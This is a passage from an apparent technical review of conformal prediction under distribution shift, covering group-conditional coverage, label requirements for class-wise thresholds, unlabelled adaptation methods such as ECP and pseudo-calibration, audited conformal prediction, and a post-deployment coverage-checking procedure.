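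For each candidate answer, the method uses the model to estimate the share of scores at that input that are no higher than the candidate's. A score of 0.8 might be at the 60th percentile for a hard input and the 99th for an easy one. Ordinary conformal prediction on a separate calibration set then chooses the cut-off for these percentiles. This percentile score has the same form as the repair of Algorithm 1 that uses a second round of calibration, but with learned distributions instead of labelled groups.

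Marginal coverage is at least 1 − α under exchangeability, however poor the model is. Within a group G of inputs,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Δ_G

where Δ_G is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the percentiles in G and in the whole population. If the model is exactly right, the percentiles have the same distribution for every group that the inputs determine, and Δ_G is zero. In practice, nobody can measure Δ_G without knowing who belongs to the group.

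The next table compares the method with ordinary conformal prediction at a 90% coverage target, with results averaged over 20 runs. The gap is the average distance between each group's coverage and 90%, in percentage points. The experiments used the group attributes only for evaluation.

| Dataset | Ordinary: coverage | Ordinary: classes per set | Ordinary: gap | Stochastic grouping: coverage | Stochastic grouping: classes per set | Stochastic grouping: gap |
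|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated diagnoses | 89.5% | 2.31 | 14.5 | 90.1% | 2.23 | 4.2 |
| Nursery school applications | 84.2% | 2.17 | 20.4 | 91.7% | 1.09 | 11.8 |
| Hospital records | 90.8% | 1.23 | 27.1 | 90.1% | 1.11 | 0.8 |
| Breast tissue images | 89.2% | 2.89 | 15.7 | 91.9% | 2.22 | 6.2 |

Stochastic grouping had the smallest gap on three of the datasets, but often by a small margin. On the tissue images, for example, Zhou and Sesia's method had a gap of 6.3 points. On the hospital records, Xu and colleagues' learned groups did slightly better, with a gap of 0.5 points. A gap of 11.8 points on the nursery applications still left many groups far from the target.

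The results for ordinary conformal prediction raise doubts about the comparison. With random splits, its average coverage should be close to 90%, but it was 84.2% on the nursery applications, too low to be explained by chance over 20 runs. On the hospital records, its coverage had a standard deviation of 10.6 points between runs, compared with 0.07 for stochastic grouping. Sampling variation alone is unlikely to produce such a difference on the same data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

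### Which changes in the mix the clusters cover

As with labelled groups, if coverage is at least 1 − α in every discovered cluster, it is also at least 1 − α under any mix of those clusters, as long as the distribution within each cluster stays the same. SpeedCP meets this condition for its estimated clusters, and posterior conformal prediction meets it for cases with the same draw frequencies.

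A hidden group has the same protection if it consists of whole clusters. If a cluster contains several groups, only their average is protected. Suppose a group makes up a share d of the calibration cases in a cluster. By the same argument as for the αδ rule,

group's miss rate within the cluster ≤ α/d

With a 90% target, a group's miss rate within a cluster can be as high as 12.5% if the group makes up 80% of the cluster, and as high as 40% if it makes up 25%.

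In the running example with two kinds of input, the natural clusters are the inputs that look like A and those that look like B. Thresholds of 0.92 and 1.20, respectively, give 90% coverage in each cluster. But B makes up only 25% of the second cluster, and that cluster's threshold misses 40% of the B cases in it, the most that 90% coverage allows for a group of that size.

Now suppose the share of inputs that look like B rises from 30% to 50%. Two different changes could have caused this:

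- The two kinds of input occur in new proportions, but each kind contains the same mix of A and B as before. Coverage is still 90%.
- The hidden mix has moved from 90/10 to 50/50. Each kind of input now contains more cases from B, and coverage falls to 75.1%.

The test inputs have the same distribution in both situations, so clustering them cannot show which change has happened. If the calibration set had group labels and the user knew that only the hidden mix could change, the user could estimate the new mix and correct for it. Without the labels, the user cannot learn from the calibration data how common each kind of input is within A and B.

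### Groups that leave no trace in the inputs

In the hardest case, A and B have the same distribution of inputs, so the test inputs look the same whatever the mix is. Any procedure that uses only the calibration data and the test inputs therefore produces the same prediction sets on average, whether B's share is 10% or 100%. With the pooled threshold, coverage is 90.0% when B's share is 10% and 47.4% when it is 100%. Algorithm 3 has the same problem, because one in ten of a test input's neighbours comes from B regardless of the new mix.

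The calibration scores do not reveal the groups either. In the pooled calibration population, 95% of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5% between 1 and 2. Many different sets of groups could have produced this distribution.

| Possible groups | Coverage of the hardest group at 0.947 | Threshold that covers 90% of every group |
|---|---|---|
| One group containing all cases | 90% | 0.947 |
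| 90% with scores uniform from 0 to 1, and 10% from 0 to 2 | 47.4% | 1.8 |
| 95% with scores uniform from 0 to 1, and 5% from 1 to 2 | 0% | 1.9 |

If the inputs carry no information about the groups, even unlimited unlabelled data cannot distinguish between the rows. Fitting a mixture model might single out one row, but only because of the model's assumptions about the number of clusters or the shape of the distribution. The αδ rule gives the right threshold for the second row with δ = 10% and for the third with δ = 5%, because the minimum share supplies information that the data lack.

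Detecting a change in such a mix requires either true answers from the test population or a new input variable whose distribution differs between the groups.

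## Checking coverage after deployment, and how many labelled cases it takes

Every correction described so far depends on assumptions that can stop holding once the model is in use. Test inputs are free to collect and reveal some of these failures, but detecting the others requires true labels, which have to be paid for.

### Testing whether any mix explains the inputs

If only the mix of groups has changed, the test inputs follow some mixture of the known groups' input distributions. A user with group labels in the calibration set can test whether they do.

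1. Reduce each input to a summary with few possible values, such as the group classifier's output sorted into bins.
2. Find the mix of the groups' calibration histograms that fits the test batch best, for example by maximum likelihood.
3. Measure the remaining misfit by adding up (observed − expected)²/expected over the bins.
4. Simulate how large the misfit would be by chance. Resample the calibration inputs within each group, draw artificial batches from the best-fitting mix, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on each. If fewer than 5% of the simulated values exceed the real one, reject the hypothesis that some mix explains the batch.

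Suppose a classifier's output for group B is always 0, 0.5 or 1, and a batch of 400 inputs arrives.

| Output for B | Share of A's inputs | Share of B's inputs | Expected count, best-fitting mix (52% B) | Count in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 195 | 180 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 40% | 122 | 160 |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 83 | 60 |

The misfit is about 20. If the data were some mix of A and B and the two histograms were known exactly, it would exceed 3.8 only 5% of the time. So either a group's inputs have changed or a new group has appeared. The average output doesn't reveal this, because it is 0.35, exactly what an even mix of A and B would give.

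With a very large batch, the test also rejects for harmless differences, so the size of the misfit matters too. Here the total variation distance between the batch and the best-fitting mix is about 10 percentage points. A change of that size within the groups can lower coverage by up to 10 points, according to Shihab and Afrin's bound. Binning can only make the distance look smaller than it is.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because drift within a group can look like a change in the mix of groups, and no test on the inputs alone can detect a change in the answers.

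### Two worlds with the same inputs

Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, using two test populations that look identical without labels. Suppose a model reads medical scans, 10% of which are faint, and the user wants to cover 90% of ill patients.

- In the first world, 5% of all patients are ill, and all of them have clear scans.
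- In the second world, the same patients with clear scans are ill, and so is every patient with a faint scan.

On faint scans, the model's score for "ill" is always above the threshold that covers 90% of the ill patients with clear scans, so the second world needs a higher threshold. The proof below shows that nobody can tell which threshold to use, and that choosing the safer threshold has a drawback.

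1. The scans have the same distribution in both worlds, and the old calibration data are the same too. Any procedure that uses only these data returns the same prediction sets with the same probabilities. A test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time in the first world also raises an alarm only 5% of the time in the second.
2. In the second world, 15% of patients are ill. Covering 90% of them allows misses for at most 1.5% of all patients, so at least 8.5 of the 10 percentage points of faint scans must have "ill" in their set.
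3. In the first world, all of those inclusions are wrong. They add 0.085 answers to the average prediction set and cover nobody.

In general, let m be the share of inputs whose answers are in doubt, and let θ be the share of the class that these inputs make up in the second world. When θ exceeds α, the extra set size is m(θ − α)/θ. This also holds for randomized procedures and with unlimited unlabelled data.

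Assuming covariate shift, label shift or subpopulation shift with labelled groups can remove the problem by ruling out one of the two worlds. This is why the earlier corrections can work without test answers. But we cannot confirm from the inputs that the world ruled out is not the real one.

### How many labels each class needs

Without such an assumption, the user has to label test cases. Han and colleagues study how many labels are needed to find a threshold for each of K classes. The thresholds must all reach the target coverage at once, and each must lie within ε of the smallest threshold that reaches it. The first condition alone needs no labels, since infinite thresholds satisfy it.

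Their procedure sorts the scores of m labelled test cases from each of the K classes and uses the k-th smallest as that class's threshold. It uses the Beta distribution of realised coverage to find the smallest k for which coverage falls below 1 − α with probability at most δ/(2K). The probability that coverage falls short in any class is then at most δ/2. The other δ/2 is the probability allowed for failure of the bound on how far the thresholds overshoot.

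If (1 − α)^m is greater than δ/(2K), even the highest score is too low to be a safe threshold, so the threshold is infinite. For a 90% target and δ = 5%, the smallest numbers of labels that give finite thresholds are as follows.

| Classes | Labels per class | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 10 | 57 | 570 |
| 60 | 74 | 4,440 |
| 345 | 91 | 31,395 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 101,000 |

Ordinary calibration by class needs only nine labels per class, but it guarantees coverage only on average over calibration draws, and not jointly for all classes. The same numbers apply to K groups if the group is recorded for each labelled case.

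A finite threshold can still be far too high. By a normal approximation, keeping coverage between 90% and 95% in all of 60 classes takes roughly 1,200 labels per class. With K classes and a permitted error of ε, the number of labels needed per class grows in proportion to log(K)/ε², provided the scores are not too sparse near the threshold. The total therefore grows like K log(K)/ε², so halving the permitted error quadruples the number of labels needed.

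No method that fixes the number of labels per class beforehand can improve on this rate. To show this, Han and colleagues arrange the classes in pairs. In each pair, one class has scores distributed as F(t) = t + a(t − t²) between 0 and 1, and the other as t − a(t − t²). For a = 0.1, the right thresholds for 90% coverage are 0.890 and 0.908. The inputs give no information about which class has which distribution, so a method that finds the thresholds accurately enough must use the labels to identify this in every pair. With n labels per class, the chance of getting a pair wrong is at least about e^(−Cε²n) for some constant C. To get all K/2 pairs right, this chance has to be around 1/K, so n must grow like log(K)/ε².

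Users who label random cases need even more labels when some classes are rare. If a class makes up 1% of cases, the user has to label about 7,400 cases to get 74 from that class. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, some of them ten times as common as others, and drew 31,395 random cases, which would have given 91 per class if the classes had been equally common. On average, 59% of the thresholds were still infinite.

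They also measured how well thresholds computed from the old labels maintain coverage under real shifts. The table compares a single threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class. Both use only old data and target 90% coverage. NTU and N-UCLA contain recordings of human actions, and the other datasets contain images.

| Shift | Classes | Overall coverage | Average of the weakest tenth of classes | Worst class | Answers per set |
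|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTU, new people | 60 | 88.1% → 88.1% | 73.5% → 81.0% | 69.9% → 77.2% | 3.85 → 4.74 |
| NTU to N-UCLA | 5 | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0% → 0.1% | 0% → 0.1% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| CIFAR-100, corrupted images | 100 | 83.8% → 82.4% | 56.4% → 70.6% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.56 → 3.61 |
| Office-Home, clip art to photos | 65 | 98.1% → 97.4% | 81.5% → 89.3% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.56 → 3.31 |
| DomainNet, sketches to photos | 345 | 97.2% → 94.5% | 86.9% → 78.0% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.88 → 13.93 |

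Separate thresholds helped in some cases and had no effect in the second row. In the last row, they nearly tripled the set size and lowered coverage for the weakest tenth of classes. In a control experiment where only the class shares changed, they kept coverage close to 90% for every class, as the theory of label shift predicts.

On NTU with new people, ordinary thresholds computed from 19 new labels per class did worse for the weakest tenth than the old separate thresholds, but did better once there were about 42 new labels per class. The procedure with the joint guarantee produced prediction sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary recalibration at 79 labels per class, and 2.25 times as large at 149.

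### Good overall coverage with failing classes

Average coverage can be misleading. In the Office-Home row, overall coverage was 98.1%, but coverage for one class was 19.2%. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, found a more widespread failure in vision-language models, which classify an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes. They calibrated three such models (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) on 25,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches of the same 1,000 classes.

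With a 90% target, overall coverage was about 86% for each model, but 10% to 12% of classes were below 70%, and the worst class had 0% coverage. Chance does not explain this, because with 50 sketches per class, a class with a true coverage of 90% would almost never measure below 70%. The share of classes below 70% is better evidence than the single worst class of 1,000.

The failing classes were those that the models recognised poorly in sketches (correlation about 0.7). The per-class accuracy, confidence and coverage that Sharma and Dutta measured on the photographs did not identify these classes, as all three had correlations below 0.2 with coverage on sketches. Even with a coverage target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage, with an average of 453 classes per prediction set.

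The next table shows the repairs tried on CLIP. Conf-OT uses the unlabelled test batch to realign the model's scores.

| Method | New information | Overall coverage | Worst class | Classes per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common threshold | None | 86.2% | 0% | 26.7 |
| Threshold per class, from photographs | None | 87.3% | 0% | 45.3 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled sketches | 89.8% | 0% | 27.9 |
| Threshold per class, from sketches | Labelled sketches | 91.1% | 75% | 39.2 |

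Conf-OT nearly restored average coverage but did not improve coverage of the worst class. Calibrating each class on guessed labels for the sketches lowered overall coverage to between 61% and 71%, because the guesses were wrong for the classes that needed help. True labels helped, but 15 labelled sketches per class, or 15,000 in total, raised coverage of the worst class only to about 53%.

Photographs and sketches differ within each class, so more than the mix of classes changed, and the coverage guarantee for per-class thresholds did not apply. A user who looked only at the 86% would not have known this.

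### Adapting with unlabelled data

Some methods adjust the threshold based on the test inputs without estimating the mix of groups. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's uncertainty, measured by the entropy of the class probabilities, −Σ p log p. This entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability and log K when K classes share it equally.

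Entropy-scaled conformal prediction (ECP) computes the entropy of the model's class probabilities for each input in the test batch and takes the 1 − α quantile, u. It then multiplies every class probability by u, or by 1 if u is less than 1, before comparing it with the old cut-off. In the squirrel example, a class needed a probability of 0.17 to enter the set. If u is 1.7, a probability of 0.10 is enough, so the marten, at 0.12, enters the set with the two squirrels.

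ECP relies on models becoming less certain as their inputs become less familiar. Kasa and colleagues found this pattern across many image datasets, and ECP came close to its target coverage on all but the most severe shifts. They state that ECP has no statistical guarantee. A second version, EACP, also retrains the model during use to lower its entropy, which makes the sets smaller.

ECP changes nothing when there are only two classes, because the entropy is at most log 2 = 0.69 and u never exceeds 1. It also doesn't correct for a model that gives high probability to wrong classes, or for a change in the mix of groups that doesn't show up in the inputs. The formula is best taken from the original paper, because *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) restates it without the minus sign in the entropy, and that version, taken literally, never enlarges a set.

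Pseudo-calibration treats the model's predictions on test inputs as if they were true answers, and calibrates on them. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, prove a lower limit for its coverage:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − (loss on old data) − (sensitivity × size of the shift)

The loss lies between 0 and 1 and counts wrong predictions as well as narrowly correct ones. The sensitivity is how fast the model's margin between classes can change as the input moves. With an 80% target, a loss of 0.15 and a shift term of 0.05, the guarantee is 60%. The theorem assumes that class shares stay the same and inputs move only a limited distance within each class, which is nearly the opposite of subpopulation shift. If class shares also change, the bound needs another penalty.

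Plain pseudo-calibration gives too little coverage because the predicted class always has the lowest score, which makes the threshold too low. With the score that Siahkali and colleagues use, a set with a finite threshold contains at most one class (barring ties), and coverage cannot exceed the model's accuracy. Their improved version raises the threshold by replacing the prediction with a random class whenever the entropy is above a cut-off. They tune the cut-off on old labelled data.

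The tests of both approaches used images with altered appearance and added noise, with a coverage target of 80%. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object. Each cell gives coverage and the average number of classes per set.

| Data and noise level | Old threshold | Improved pseudo-calibration | ECP, squared entropy | Labelled test cases |
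|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.6 | 37.2%, 0.45 | 75.7%, 2.65 | 80.4%, 3.21 | 80.4%, 3.18 |
| MNIST, 2.0 | 23.9%, 0.41 | 52.5%, 2.27 | 61.7%, 3.11 | 80.3%, 5.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.9 | 51.5%, 0.86 | 90.9%, 3.84 | 60.5%, 1.18 | 79.8%, 2.34 |
| CIFAR-10, 1.5 | 30.0%, 0.83 | 78.4%, 4.84 | 38.6%, 1.24 | 80.0%, 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100, 0.3 | 75.4%, 4.52 | 93.1%, 15.23 | 94.8%, 17.30 | 79.6%, 5.76 |

Both methods usually beat the old threshold, sometimes by a lot. But ECP's coverage was almost exactly right on one row and 41 points too low on another, and a user without labels could not have told which row applied.

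### What a few hundred labels buy

To measure coverage, a user labels a random sample of recent cases and counts how many of their prediction sets contained the true answer. For coverage near 90%, the number of cases needed for a margin of error e at 95% confidence is

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / e²

This gives 138 cases for a margin of 5 percentage points, about 384 for 3 points and about 3,457 for 1 point. Checking coverage separately for each group takes that many cases from each group. If a group makes up 10% of the population, getting 384 cases from it means labelling about 3,840 cases drawn at random, unless group membership is recorded and the user can sample from the group directly.

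Large drops in coverage can be detected with far fewer labelled cases. An alarm set at 16 or more misses in 100 cases has about a 4% chance of going off if coverage really is 90%. In the running example with a 50/50 mix, where coverage has dropped to 71.1%, it almost always goes off. If coverage has dropped only to 85%, it goes off 43% of the time. Using 384 cases and an alarm at 49 misses raises that to about 90%.

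The same 100 labelled cases could instead be used to set a new threshold, equal to the 91st smallest of their scores. If they are a random sample of the population to be predicted, average coverage returns to 90.1%. This works for any kind of shift and needs no group labels. In the running example, the ideal threshold is 1.6, and the new threshold falls between 1.39 and 1.78 in 90% of samples. Restoring average coverage therefore takes fewer labels than confirming it to within three points. But the cases used to set the threshold cannot also be used to check it. B's coverage would also still be only about 80%.

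The labelled sample has to be random. If a hospital learns the true diagnosis only for patients it sends for further tests, coverage among those patients is weak evidence of coverage among the rest.

### A second model that predicts failures

Recalibration corrects average coverage, but a user who also wants to protect the hard cases has to find them first. Audited conformal prediction uses a second model to find them. In *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026) split the new labelled cases in half. On the first half, they train an audit model that uses the input, the old model's confidence and similar signals to predict the probability r(x) that the old model's top answer is correct. They use the second half for calibration in one of two ways.

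- **Corrected probabilities.** Give the old model's top class the probability r(x), divide the rest among the other classes, and run ordinary conformal prediction on the result. This guarantees only average coverage.
- **Reliability groups.** Guarantee coverage among cases with r(x) above and below several cut-offs, such as 0.5 and 0.7, using the method of Gibbs and colleagues.

The second guarantee applies to the groups that the audit model defines. For the truly unreliable cases, coverage can fall below the target by up to (1 + α) × (share of cases on the wrong side of the cut-off) / (share of unreliable cases). If 2% of cases are on the wrong side and 10% are unreliable, a 90% target guarantees only 68% coverage for the unreliable cases.

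Zhou and colleagues tested this with 10% of the test cases shifted. The shifted cases have random answers in the simulated data, come from another hospital in Camelyon17 (tissue images checked for tumours), and have badly distorted contrast in CIFAR-10. Each cell shows coverage for the least reliable cases and the average set size over all cases, at a 90% coverage target.

| Data and new labels | Recalibration only | Corrected probabilities | Reliability groups | Retrained model |
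|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 200 | 45.1%, 1.24 | 66.8%, 1.91 | 74.1%, 2.22 | 81.1%, 3.78 |
| Simulated, 1,000 | 44.8%, 1.19 | 84.0%, 1.76 | 90.2%, 1.94 | 67.6%, 2.42 |
| Camelyon17, 200 | 17.9%, 1.03 | 63.6%, 1.07 | 74.5%, 1.12 | 85.8%, 1.39 |
| Camelyon17, 2,000 | 24.1%, 1.04 | 89.7%, 1.03 | 87.9%, 1.06 | 91.1%, 1.13 |
| CIFAR-10, 2,000 | 45.8%, 1.93 | 88.8%, 3.53 | 80.3%, 2.70 | 81.0%, 5.59 |

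Overall coverage was close to 90% or slightly above in every cell. More labels did not help the hard cases under plain recalibration, but the audit model helped them once it had several hundred labels. Retraining the whole model covered the hardest tissue images better than auditing did at both sample sizes, but it produced larger prediction sets. Auditing is therefore mainly a way to keep the sets small.

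Corrected probabilities work especially well on the tissue images because there are only two possible answers. The old model classified only about 17% of the least reliable images correctly, so when the audit model identifies such an image, the opposite answer is the better guess. The correction doesn't help if the hidden groups have the same inputs.

### A checking procedure

For every case, the user should log the input or its embedding, the scores of all candidate answers, the prediction set, the threshold and the model version. The scores let the user work out later what coverage any other threshold would have given. As cases arrive, the user should select some at random to label, and record their groups if possible. The user can then run the comparisons, starting with the least expensive.

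1. Compare the new inputs with the calibration inputs in their old mix.
2. If they differ, fit the best mix and test whether it explains them.
3. Measure coverage on the labelled sample, even if the inputs look unchanged, because of the two-worlds problem. Compare it with the coverage that the estimated mix predicts.
4. Within each group, compare the new scores at the true answer with the calibration scores.

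In the running example, if B makes up an estimated 50% of cases, the expected coverage at the old threshold is 71.1%. If measured coverage on 384 labelled cases is 70%, the change in the mix accounts for the drop. If it is 60%, something else has changed too.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs fit a new mix, and coverage is as predicted | The mix has changed | Reweight the calibration scores to the new mix |
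| Inputs fit no mix | A group's inputs have changed, or there is a new group | Label the cases that fit worst, and use cautious sets meanwhile |
| Inputs look unchanged, coverage is low, and scores within groups are the same | The mix has changed in a way the inputs do not show | Recalibrate on new labels, or use the largest group threshold |
| Scores within a group have changed | The answers or inputs in that group have changed | Recalibrate that group on new labels |
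| Overall coverage is on target, but one group is low | The average hides the group | Set separate thresholds, or use the largest one if test groups are unknown |

Frequent checks produce false alarms. A weekly test at the 5% level gives two or three a year even if nothing changes, and testing ten groups separately each week gives about 26. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests reduces the total but slows detection.

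The user can use cautious prediction sets between an alarm and the arrival of enough labels. The largest group threshold is enough if the scores within the groups still match the calibration data. If they don't, or if the inputs don't fit any mix of the groups, the user can calibrate on another population that already has labels, but only if it is harder than the new inputs. Sharma and Dutta found that thresholds calibrated on sketches covered 93% of ordinary photographs, but thresholds calibrated on a mildly harder set of photographs covered only 88% of sketches.

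Another option is to pass cases with large prediction sets to a person. Sharma and Dutta kept only the sketches with at most five classes in their prediction sets. Depending on the model, this kept 47% to 74% of all sketches, with coverage of 88% to 90% among those kept. This result comes from one dataset and carries no guarantee, so the cases the system keeps need their own labelled sample to check coverage.
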